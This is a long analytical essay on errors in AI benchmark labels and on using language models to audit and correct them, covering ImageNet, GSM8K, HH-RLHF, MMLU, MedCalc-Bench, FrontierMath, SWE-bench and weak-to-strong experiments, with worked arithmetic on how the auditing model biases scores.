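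The corrections affected which model looked best. Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labeled images in stages to simulate a noisier test set. On the corrected labels, the small classifier ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the prevalence of originally mislabeled images rose by 6%. This fits their finding that larger models were better at reproducing the original mistakes.

### Flags from language models

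GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems with 1,319 test questions. For a revised version called GSM8K-Platinum (2025), Vendrow and colleagues ran several leading models and inspected the 219 questions on which at least one model gave a different answer from the recorded one. They confirmed 99 answers, corrected 10 and removed the other 110 questions, often because the wording was ambiguous.

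Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 mistakes on the original test. On the revised version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17. If both were among the models whose mistakes triggered a review, and the reviewers were right, the gap of 15 is exact, because any errors left in the answer key give both models the same credit. Claude's total of 2 is much less certain, because nobody reviewed the other 1,100 questions. If the key is wrong on two of them and every model gave the same wrong answer, Claude actually made four mistakes.

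Berriche and colleagues audited cybersecurity benchmarks containing 48,662 scored questions. Their verifier confirmed errors in 23.8% of the flagged questions it checked, and they state that this figure measures the precision of the flags, not the error rate of the benchmarks. Their caution is justified because the unflagged questions could contain more errors than the verifier confirmed. If the model vote covered every question, about 47,500 were never flagged, and a 1% error rate among those would add about 475 wrong labels, twice the 238 the verifier confirmed.

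### Item response theory

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared flagged items with unflagged ones. They ran 114 models on 20,986 items pooled from seven benchmarks. Some items are multiple-choice questions about science or math, but most ask which of two or more chatbot replies is better, with the preferred reply as the gold label.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and, at the same time, how each question behaves. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the chance that a model of ability *θ* matches an item's label is

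*c* + (*d* − *c*) × 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The weakest models match the label with probability *c*, and the strongest with probability *d*. A hard item with a correct label has a high *b*, but strong enough models still answer it correctly, so *d* is close to 1. If the label is wrong and strong models give the true answer, they match the label less often than weak models do, and *d* is close to 0.

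Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability. They then fitted every item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted the models' answers better. The table shows the two curves for an item with four options, using *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25.

| Model's ability (*θ*) | Chance of matching the label if *d* = 1 | Chance of matching the label if *d* = 0 |
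|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 33.9% | 22.0% |
| 0 (average) | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 (strong) | 98.7% | 0.4% |

This method works better than counting how many models disagree with a label. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of its 200 most suspicious items were mislabeled according to GPT-5.4, which judged all the labels. Ranking items by how many of the 114 models disagreed gave 73.5%. Ranking by disagreement among only the ten most able models gave 91.5%, so most of the improvement comes from focusing on strong models. The method also needs many models. When it used all 114, 98% of its 100 most suspicious items were mislabeled, compared with 71% when it used only seven.

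However, the method can miss errors that models share. Land and Bikel estimated ability from how often models match the labels, so if strong models repeat a wrong label and weak models don't, the match rate rises with estimated ability, as it does for a good item. The method can also flag a good question that contains a trap. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test written by experts. Land and Bikel assumed that the experts' answers were right and suggest that weak models guessed while stronger ones converged on a tempting wrong option.

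### Why a 3% error rate matters

The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted. GPT-5.4 was given each item along with other models' arguments for and against the label. It classified 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged items as mislabeled or subjective, where "subjective" means that either answer was acceptable.

The 3% fault rate among unflagged items still adds up to many faults, because far more items are unflagged than flagged. In a test set of 1,000 items with 50 flagged, these rates imply about 41 faults among the flagged items and 28 among the other 950. Reviewers who fixed every flagged fault would leave about two fifths of the 69 faults in place. In Land and Bikel's data, the same arithmetic gives about 710 faults among flagged items and 550 among unflagged ones.

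Some unflagged items are also disputed. Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models (those that write out an answer) agreed with each other, so at least one model disagreed with the label on every item they kept. Reviewing every item that any model disputed would have meant reviewing more than 90% of the collection. A group of models this large therefore needs a stricter rule for flagging items, and a stricter rule misses more errors.

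All the generative models rejected the label on 27 of the removed items. Land and Bikel checked these by hand and judged 22 mislabeled and five subjective. Every generative model matched the label on the other 1,658 or so. These items are undisputed in the strictest sense, and the 3% figure doesn't cover them.

GPT-5.4's verdicts are the other weak point. Land and Bikel refitted their curves without GPT-5.4's answers and got almost the same ranking, so its votes did not create the result. But it may still share mistakes with the other strong models. If they all accept a wrong label, GPT-5.4 may accept it too, which would make the 3% too low. If it instead wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels, about a third of the 3% is false alarms. The researchers reviewed the most suspicious flagged items by hand, but that doesn't show how many unflagged items are faulty. Having people check 300 unflagged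 items at random would help estimate that rate. If they found nine faults, it would be between about 1.4% and 5.6%.

"Mislabeled" is also harder to define when the task is to choose the better reply. In the hard chat section of the RM-Bench benchmark, the method flagged 112 of 349 items. This section pairs a short reply with a longer, well-formatted one containing a planted error, to test whether models prefer style over substance. Land and Bikel object that the short replies are often too short to be useful. They seem right in one case, where the user asked for an escargot recipe and the supposedly better reply was a one-sentence summary. But if models overvalue long replies, relabeling such items based on model outputs would reward the bias the test was meant to detect.

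### The HH-RLHF test set

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset also consists of pairs of chatbot replies, each labeled with the one a human rater preferred. In one test item, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is safe to drive. The rater preferred a reply suggesting that the user try driving to find out over one recommending a bus or an Uber.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for such labels among the 8,552 test pairs. They had a model estimate the probability of the rater's choice, first with no example and then after seeing a similar pair with its label. They repeated this with 15 similar pairs and flagged 450 items whose average shift in probability was unusually high or low compared with their neighbors'. This can catch a label that looks normal on its own but conflicts with how raters judged similar conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared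 each flagged item with the neighbor that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was wrong.

Gemini found problems in 31.5% of the flagged items and 18.4% of a random sample. The random sample would have included a few flagged items, and the rate among unflagged items is about 17.7% after adjusting for them. The table below applies the rates from both audits to all the items each one covered.

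| Audit | Flagged items | Faults among them | Unflagged items | Faults among them | Share of faults left after fixing flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bikel | 874 | 81% | 18,290 | 3% | 44% |
| Song and colleagues | 450 | 31.5% | 8,102 | about 17.7% | 91% |

If Gemini's verdicts are right, correcting every flagged HH-RLHF label would still leave about 1,400 wrong ones. The flags did better on the training data. Gemini found fault with 12.0% of the never-flagged items that Song and colleagues sampled there, compared with 32.1% and 36.6% for the two kinds of flagged item.

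These rates depend heavily on which model is the judge. Song and colleagues also had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the flagged pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, including some in the neighboring items. At least two of the three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. Gemini found an error in 38.4% of the pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Any two of them agreed on whether a pair contained an error in 60–68% of cases, which is not much better than the about 54–57% expected by chance at those rates.

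Song and colleagues attribute the differences to how strict each model is, and offer other evidence that the confirmed errors are real. Three further models disagreed with the human label on 35–39% of all test items, but on 73–83% of the errors that Gemini confirmed and 87–95% of those that all three judges confirmed. But the same three models also disagreed with 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. The researchers acknowledge that the agreement may partly reflect preferences that language models share.

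The 18.4% for random items could therefore mean that the raters were careless or that Gemini has different standards. Song and colleagues' instructions gave harmlessness priority over helpfulness, and some of the original raters may have weighed the two differently. Human reviewers could have helped separate these explanations by judging a few hundred random pairs without seeing Gemini's verdict or the original label.

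### Items chosen without a model

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to virology. Gema and colleagues (2025) had experts recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject to create MMLU-Redux, a revision described in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. No model influenced which questions the experts saw, so the sample should contain shared errors in roughly the same proportion as the full exam.

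The experts found errors in 6.49% of the questions, or about 370 of the 5,700. The errors include wrong answer keys, unclear questions and questions with several right answers. The rate varied widely between subjects. In virology it was 57%, give or take about 10 points, so that one subject accounts for about 15% of all the errors. Anyone who samples undisputed items should therefore spread the sample across subjects, because a simple random sample of 200 MMLU questions would include only two or three on virology.

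The experts' corrections also make shared errors easy to count. Researchers could run a candidate auditing model over the 5,700 questions and count how many of the wrong answer keys it repeats.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared model review with expert review on BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks for AI agents. Experts had already re-reviewed 50 of the tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues and had five models look for problems in the same tasks. Together the models found 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%) for less than $15.

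This comparison is a much more direct test of how much model auditors miss than the share of flags that people confirm. But with only 24 issues, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 95%, and the comparison can't count issues that both the experts and the models missed. The models also looked for contradictions between the instructions, the reference solution and the scoring script, which is different from disputing a label because they could find a fault without solving the task correctly themselves.

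Tu and colleagues found 12 defects in another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, and its makers confirmed them. Because the list came from Tu and colleagues' own auditing, they do not treat the share of these defects that each model finds as an independent measure of what models miss.

### How often models make the same mistake

Degtiarev and colleagues tested models on MMStar, which has four options per question. When two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after a shuffle that paired wrong answers to different questions.

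The shuffled figure is probably a little low as a baseline. A wrong answer to one question can be the correct letter for another, so shuffled answers match about a quarter of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of the same question would agree a third of the time, and the measured overlap is still about twice that.

Suppose three auditing models all miss the same 100 correctly labeled four-option questions. If each model picked its wrong option independently and at random, all three would choose the same one on about 11 questions. If each pair of models agreed on 70 of the questions, all three would agree on 55 to 70. A rule that flags an item when every model chooses the same alternative to the label would therefore raise roughly five to six times as many false alarms on these questions as it would if the models chose independently. To keep the correct labels,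 reviewers would have to overrule all three models each time.

Degtiarev and colleagues count an answer as wrong when it differs from the gold label, so some of the overlap may come from questions where the models are right and the label is wrong. The 134 questions on which all the models' readable answers agreed on an option other than the gold label could include many such cases. Nobody has reviewed these 134 questions, so the overlap in real mistakes could be smaller than 64–74%.

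Their figure also comes entirely from disputed questions, since both models had to differ from the label, so it is only indirect evidence about shared errors. But if models tend to choose the same wrong options, and one of those is the recorded answer, several models may match it.

A model that has learned from the benchmark's own labels is a particularly poor auditor. Reward models score chatbot replies and are used to train other models. Land and Bikel found that one of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the suspect labels on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its makers may have tuned it to do well on them. Either way, a maintainer who used it as the only auditor would have sent just 22% of those items to review.

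Software bugs can also hide disagreements. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program copied gold labels into the models' answers, which hid most of the disagreement and left 12 unanimous objections instead of 134. The researchers later fixed the bug.

### Scoring models released after the audit

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note and a script to calculate the score. As a result, many of the benchmark's errors came from GPT-4. One of them was a value that no living patient could have, possibly because GPT-4 confused hemoglobin with albumin.

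In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to audit the 1,047 test labels in two ways. First, five copies of the model checked each label and its derivation, and at least four objected to 279 labels, or 26.6%. Five copies then recalculated each score without seeing the original, and enough of them agreed to produce a new label for 887 items. The new labels differed from the old ones by more than 5% on 220 items, and on another 66 the copies concluded that the note didn't allow an answer. That puts the share of faulty labels at 27.3%, close to the first estimate. But the same model made both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

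Physicians checked 50 of the items on which the old and new labels differed most. Each item went to one physician, who usually calculated the score without seeing either label. The physician's answer agreed with the new label on 37 items and the old label on 10. The new labels are clearly better on this group, though about a quarter were still wrong according to the physicians' answers. No physician checked the roughly 600 items on which Gemini's answer was within 5% of the old label. GPT-4 and Gemini might misread a note in the same way, so the old label and Gemini's answer could both be wrong, and checking a random sample of these items would have been useful.

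In February 2026, Ye and colleagues used the 887 items to test four models released after the audit. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher on the new ones. None of the four had voted on the labels, which removes the most direct form of circularity, where a model is scored against answers it helped write.

The new labels still depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments. If all five copies misapplied a scoring rule, their mistake became the new label, and a later model gains a point for repeating it. The correlated errors on MMStar make this a realistic concern, especially for newer versions of Gemini. The set also leaves out 160 items on which Gemini's copies disagreed. These are probably among the hardest, so scores may be higher than they would be on the whole test.

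Ye and colleagues avoided part of this problem in one experiment by training two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on the original labels and the other on Gemini's, and scoring both against physicians' answers. Scores rose from 28% to 51.9% with Gemini's labels and to 38.4% with the original ones. Gemini did not contribute to the physicians' answers, so this is good evidence that its labels are closer to medical judgment where the two sets differ. But its disagreements with the original labels determined which 50 items the physicians saw, so the experiment can't show how many errors the two sets share.

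## Scores before and after correction: FrontierMath and SWE-bench

After correcting a benchmark, maintainers usually publish new scores, most of them higher than the old ones. A higher score for the auditing model doesn't show that the corrections are right, because reviewing only the items it disputed can't lower its score. The scores of unrelated models are better evidence. Suppose the recorded answer to a math problem is 4,096, the auditing model gets 5,040, and a reviewer changes the record to 5,040. The auditing model gains a point whether or not 5,040 is right. A model from another developer gains a point only if it also answered 5,040, which is unlikely unless that answer is right or both models made the same mistake.

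If the auditing model overtakes other models after the correction, maintainers have a reason to check some of the items it didn't flag as wrong. An unchanged ranking is weaker evidence that the correction was fair, since a two-point bias won't reorder models that are ten points apart.

### Errors in two fifths of the problems

The research organization Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The problems fall into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a large integer or a complicated expression, so guessing rarely works.

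Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham wrote that the original estimate was 7%, counting fatal ambiguities and faults in the answers or scoring scripts. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems at that point, and Burnham assumed 10% to be cautious. The 2% did not include undetected errors. According to systems-analysis.ru, an earlier second review of 35 problems had found two wrong answers and six cases of missing assumptions. If those were eight different problems, they made up 23% of the sample, and the true rate could have been from about 10% to 40%.

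On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. It released version 2 on June 12, with these changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Unchanged | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
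| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 172 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 31 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 203 | 42% |

### What Epoch AI has not documented

Press reports named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model that did the flagging. Epoch AI did not name a model in the May notice, the version 2 changelog or the newsletter announcing the release, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Nor did it say there whether the AI reviewed every problem or only those that models had failed. It gave no details of how mathematicians checked the flags or how many they rejected, and did not mention checking a sample of unflagged problems. Its index of math research, *AI in math*, lists no separate report on the review.

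Which errors the review could find also depends on what the AI saw. If it only compared its own answer with the recorded one, the review was a search for disputed items and would miss errors common to both answers. If it read the mathematicians' written solutions, it could have found a gap in an argument even where the answers matched. But a model reading a solution may also accept a plausible mistake that it would have avoided by working alone.

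The review appears to have gone beyond the first flags. A third of 350 is about 117 problems, but Epoch AI corrected or removed 147. Even if every early flag was valid, that leaves about 30 problems unaccounted for. The AI may have flagged them later, or the mathematicians may have noticed them while checking the others. Some may also have had lesser errors that the May figure left out.

Checking a sample of the 203 unchanged problems would be expensive, because a mathematician might need days to solve one independently, but it would be informative. If mathematicians solved 60 of them, chosen at random, and found no errors, the whole group would probably contain no more than eight errors.

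An easier check would use old results. For 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, at least one model had matched the recorded answer by October 2025. Between 162 and 172 of those 290 turned out to have no known error, depending on how many of the faulty problems were among the ten public ones. So either models had already solved nearly every sound problem at least once, or they had matched the recorded answer on some faulty ones. The second seems more likely, because the best single run had scored 29%.

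A model can match the recorded answer to a faulty problem without sharing an error with the problem's author, if it guesses an assumption that the author forgot to state. Epoch AI could identify the shared errors that its review caught by counting the old model answers that matched the original recorded answer but not the corrected one. If there were none, the review might not have examined any of the problems that models appeared to solve.

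### OpenAI's access to the problems

The auditor's identity matters more here than on most benchmarks, because OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it gets only the problem statements. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, before the correction OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 237 of the solutions, plus the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on this material.

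If an OpenAI model had nevertheless learned the recorded solutions, it would have been bad at finding errors in them, because it would have reproduced the mathematicians' mistakes instead of flagging them.

Scores on the original problems don't show clear signs of this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI says that neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same Tier 4 pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it didn't. One possible reason is that more of the faulty problems were among the 28, but Epoch AI has not said how many were in each group.

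The ownership agreement may also have limited the choice of auditor. Epoch AI can test any developer's model on the problems, but it can't share the questions and answers with other parties without OpenAI's written permission. An ordinary test sends a model only the question, while an audit in which the model reads the solution would also send the answer. Such an audit may be easier to arrange with an OpenAI model. Outsiders can't check the problems themselves, because only 12 of the 338 are public.

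### A rise too large for the corrections alone

Epoch AI reports that scores on version 2 are "higher across the board". This is good evidence that many corrections were right, because the answers are hard to guess. If the new answers were one model's mistakes, other developers' models would seldom have matched them.

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from 35.4% before the correction to 72.5% after it. Too few problems were corrected to account for most of that rise, although Digital Applied attributes most of it to them. The calculation in the table starts with the old result and uses the most generous assumptions possible.

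| Step | Private problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Tier 4 | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |
| Remove seven problems, all of which GPT-5.5 had failed | 17 of 41 | 41.5% |
| Correct 12 problems, all of which GPT-5.5 had failed and now gets right | 29 of 41 | 70.7% |

Even the last figure is below the 72.5% that Digital Applied reports and the roughly 75% in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If these figures cover the same 41 problems, GPT-5.5 must have solved some unchanged problems that it had failed before. It probably also solved one or two of the faulty problems before the correction, or failed one or two after it, so the part of the increase that the correction doesn't explain is probably larger.

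Letting models think for longer could account for some of this. Epoch AI's standard limit in October 2025 was 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, and the limit for version 2 is a million. GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 25% to 29% when Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold. It's unclear which limit applied to GPT-5.5's earlier run. Chance also affects scores, since a second run of GPT-5 solved about 16 problems that the first had missed.

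Epoch AI could isolate the effect of the corrections by scoring the answers from the old runs against the corrected answer key. This would work for problems where only the recorded answer had changed. If a problem's wording had also changed, the model would have to attempt it again.

Digital Applied gives scores before and after the correction for only one other system, Google's AI co-mathematician. Its score rose from 48% to 75.6%, which cut its error rate by 53%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was the auditor, these similar reductions suggest that the role gave it no large advantage. The comparison is rough, however, because the Google system's earlier run had no limit on computing power, unlike those of other models.

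### What the new rankings show

Epoch AI says the rankings on version 2 are similar to the old ones. Digital Applied infers that the errors had affected all models proportionally. That is plausible for the errors Epoch AI fixed, but a stable ranking is weak evidence about those that remain, because an error that every model repeats doesn't change their order.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads the corrected Tier 4 with 88%, about 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Digital Applied lists no earlier Tier 4 score for Fable 5, so its lead is not evidence that the correction changed the ranking. But the correction did not put an OpenAI model first. If GPT-5.5 was the auditor and the mathematicians checked its flags correctly, any shared errors would make Fable 5's lead look smaller than it is.

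The top scores on Tiers 1–3 are much closer. Epoch AI ranks Fable 5 first with 87%, while a secondary leaderboard cited by Digital Applied has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 87.7% to 87.0%. With 285 private problems, 0.7 points is two problems. A single shared error could produce that gap because it can shift both scores.

### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Such a score would have been suspicious on the original set, because if all 19 faulty problems had wrong recorded answers, a model that made no mistakes would have scored only 62% on the full 50.

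On the corrected set, Astra's answer differs from the recorded answer on only one problem. If two or more recorded answers are still wrong, Astra must have given the same wrong answer on all of them except possibly one. Such shared errors seem less likely here than on ImageNet, because Astra would usually have to make the same mistake as a mathematician in a long calculation, or have seen the recorded answer.

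Access to the solutions can't explain the whole score if Epoch AI has kept private the 20 Tier 4 problems it withheld from OpenAI. At least 13 of those remained after seven problems were removed, and Astra solved all or all but one of them. Astra's agreement with the 12 corrected answers is weaker evidence that those answers are right, because an OpenAI model may have helped to find them.

The score therefore suggests that most of the Tier 4 answers are right and that Astra can find them. It doesn't show whether Astra or the recorded answer is wrong on the last problem. With so few problems, the score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 87% on similar problems.

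A right answer also doesn't show that a model did the work the problem's author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the reasoning. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark that depends less on recorded answers, because models must submit proofs that a computer can check.

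### SWE-bench: when tests replace labels

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and automated tests then check whether the change works. A problem can have many correct fixes, so the tests take the place of a gold label.

A test can be too strict or too lenient. Suppose the task is to make a program ignore capitalization when it sorts names. A test is too strict if it requires a function name that isn't in the task description, because it rejects correct fixes that use a different name. It is too lenient if it tries only lowercase names, because it accepts a program that still has the bug.

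In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. These make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. In July, OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, to be broken. The 16% is a lower bound because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so the two percentages don't show that SWE-bench Pro is the worse benchmark.

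Examining failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict. When several strong models fail the same problem, their fixes may all be correct. A test that is too lenient passes wrong fixes, so reviewers are less likely to examine the problem. Repairing only the strict tests can therefore replace a score that is too low with one that is too high. For example, suppose a model writes 400 correct fixes and 100 wrong ones, and the tests reject 60 of the correct fixes and accept 30 of the wrong ones. The model scores 370 out of 500, or 74%. Repairing the strict tests raises this to 430, or 86%, although only 80% of its fixes are correct.

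A model can benefit more easily from a lenient test in SWE-bench than from an error in FrontierMath's answer key. A lenient test may accept thousands of different faulty programs, so unrelated models can all gain from it without making the same mistake. On FrontierMath, a wrong answer earns a point only if it matches the incorrect answer on record.

An audit of problems that models fail can also miss overly strict tests. A model that saw the original fix during training may use the function name the tests require, even though the description doesn't mention it. If enough models do this, the problem no longer looks hard and auditors may skip it. A new model that writes a correct fix under another name still fails.

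To find both kinds of fault, auditors would need to read a random sample of passing fixes as well as failing ones. They would also need to check each passing fix against the task description, because rerunning the same tests would repeat the mistake.

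## Judging models that may be more accurate than their annotators

A model that is more accurate than its annotators is hard to score fairly. It loses a point on the original labels whenever it is right and the annotators were wrong. If the labels are corrected with its help, it can gain points for repeating the annotators' mistakes or for leading a reviewer to accept a wrong answer.

A fair and competent reviewer can still establish that such a model is more accurate than the original labels by checking only the items where the two disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those items don't affect the comparison. Beyer and colleagues' finding that BiT-L had surpassed the ImageNet labels is a claim of this kind. But checking only the disputed items can't show how accurate the model is, because the errors it shares with the labels stay in the test set. A still better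 model would be marked wrong wherever it answered those items correctly, so maintainers could rank it below the first model even after establishing that the first model had beaten their annotators.

### When reviewers can't tell which answer is right

Questions that a model answers more accurately than its annotators may also be hard for reviewers. Suppose the model and the labels disagree on 60 items, with the model right on 35 and the labels right on 25. A reviewer who always finds the right answer would give the model a lead of 10 items, but one who is right 60% of the time would give it an average lead of only 2. In about a third of reviews at that 60% accuracy, the labels would come out ahead by chance.

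A reviewer who can't follow either argument may choose the more convincing one. If the reviewer chooses the model's explanation 60% of the time whether or not it is right, they will side with the model on 36 of 60 items and with the labels on 24, even if the model was right on only 25.

Adding reviewers helps only if they know enough to do better than chance. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that one expert's label beats the average of ten crowdworkers' labels on closely related classes. Letting reviewers answer "can't tell" means they don't have to guess, but it limits the comparison to disputes that people can settle, where a model's advantage over people is probably smallest.

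Maintainers could include disputed items whose correct labels they already know from other evidence, and measure how often reviewers accept the model's answer when it is wrong. If this happens often, the reviewers' other verdicts deserve little weight. But the known items may be easier than the rest, so reviewers could pass this test and still be guessing on the hardest items.

### Weak-to-strong experiments

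People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced a way to study this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

They first trained the small model on gold labels, which they call ground truth, and had it label new examples. A much larger model, the student, then trained on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on gold labels and called its accuracy the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the weak supervisor's accuracy toward the ceiling:

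PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means it matches the ceiling. Across 22 language tasks, the largest student had a median PGR of about 25% with the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students without this reward usually had a PGR of only about 10%.

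Burns and colleagues use gold labels to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model and score all three models. They acknowledge that such labels won't exist for tasks that people can't evaluate. They discuss two main ways their setup differs from supervising superhuman AI, but neither concerns errors in the gold labels.

Random errors in the test labels would have little effect on performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns and colleagues gave every language task two possible answers, so a labeling error flips the correct answer to the wrong one. Suppose the true accuracies are 80% for the supervisor, 90% for the student and 95% for the ceiling model, which gives a PGR of 66.7%. Flipping 5% of the test labels at random lowers the expected scores to 77%, 86% and 90.5%. The student's and the ceiling model's leads over the supervisor both shrink by a tenth, so PGR stays at 66.7%.

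Systematic errors are more serious because the ceiling model trains on labels from the same source as the test labels, so it can learn the annotators' systematic mistakes and gain points for reproducing them. The student is exposed to those mistakes only indirectly, through the supervisor's predictions. Part of the gap may therefore come from the ceiling model's skill at predicting annotators, which would make the student look worse than it is. This could contribute to the low PGR on reward modeling, where the gold labels are people's preferences between chatbot replies, but Burns and colleagues did not test that explanation.

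### The auditing model can raise or lower PGR

Correcting the test set with one of the three models introduces a different bias. Suppose the ceiling model audits a test set of 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, and a perfect reviewer settles the disputes, but 20 wrong labels remain because the model gave the same wrong answers. On each of those 20 items, the other two models can only repeat the error or answer correctly and lose a point.

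| Model | True accuracy | Shared errors it repeats | Shared errors it answers correctly | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 80.0% | 11 | 9 | 80.2% |
| Student | 90.0% | 12 | 8 | 90.4% |
| Ceiling model | 95.0% | 20 | 0 | 97.0% |

The true PGR is 10/15, or 66.7%. The corrected scores give 10.2/16.8, or 60.7%, mainly because the unearned points have raised the ceiling.

If another model does the auditing, PGR can move the other way. The next table uses the same true accuracies and number of shared errors, on the assumption that the student and its supervisor give the same wrong answer on 14 of the 20 items they both get wrong.

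| Auditing model | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true accuracies) | 80.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 66.7% |
| Ceiling model | 80.2% | 90.4% | 97.0% | 60.7% |
| Student | 80.8% | 92.0% | 95.4% | 76.7% |
| Weak supervisor | 82.0% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 66.7% |

In general, the measured PGR is too low when the student's bias is smaller than a weighted average of the ceiling model's bias and the supervisor's bias. The weight on the ceiling model's bias is the true PGR, and the weight on the supervisor's bias is one minus the true PGR. In the first example, this average is 1.4 points and the student's bias is 0.4. A student that does the auditing has the largest possible bias, so its measured PGR can't be too low.

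When the weak supervisor audits the test set, PGR can be biased up or down, depending on how closely the student copies the supervisor. The three biases in the table happen to leave PGR unchanged, but it would rise to 72.7% if the student repeated 18 of the 20 shared errors instead of 14, and fall to 57.6% if it repeated only 8. Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of the supervisor's errors, since they often agreed with it on more items than it got right. The confidence reward reduced this copying, which would lower the student's score on the shared errors if the supervisor had audited the test set.

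A narrow gap makes these biases worse. If the true accuracies are 90%, 93% and 95%, PGR is 60%. Raising only the ceiling model's score by two points lowers PGR to 43%.

As with a panel of auditing models, researchers can avoid the bias by having people review every item on which any of the three models disagrees with the gold label. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the differences between the scores are exact, and so is PGR. In this example, people would have to review many items because the weak supervisor alone is wrong on a fifth of them.

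### Recent experiments on test sets with known errors

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) computed PGR on GSM8K, the math test that GSM8K-Platinum corrects. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used ImageNet-C, a set of distorted ImageNet photos. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion. Volkov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-C inherits ImageNet's label errors. Those errors may have had little effect on the result, but rescoring the three models' predictions on ReImageNet's labels would show how much.

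Label errors are a greater concern when researchers use PGR as a target. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better training methods. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days.

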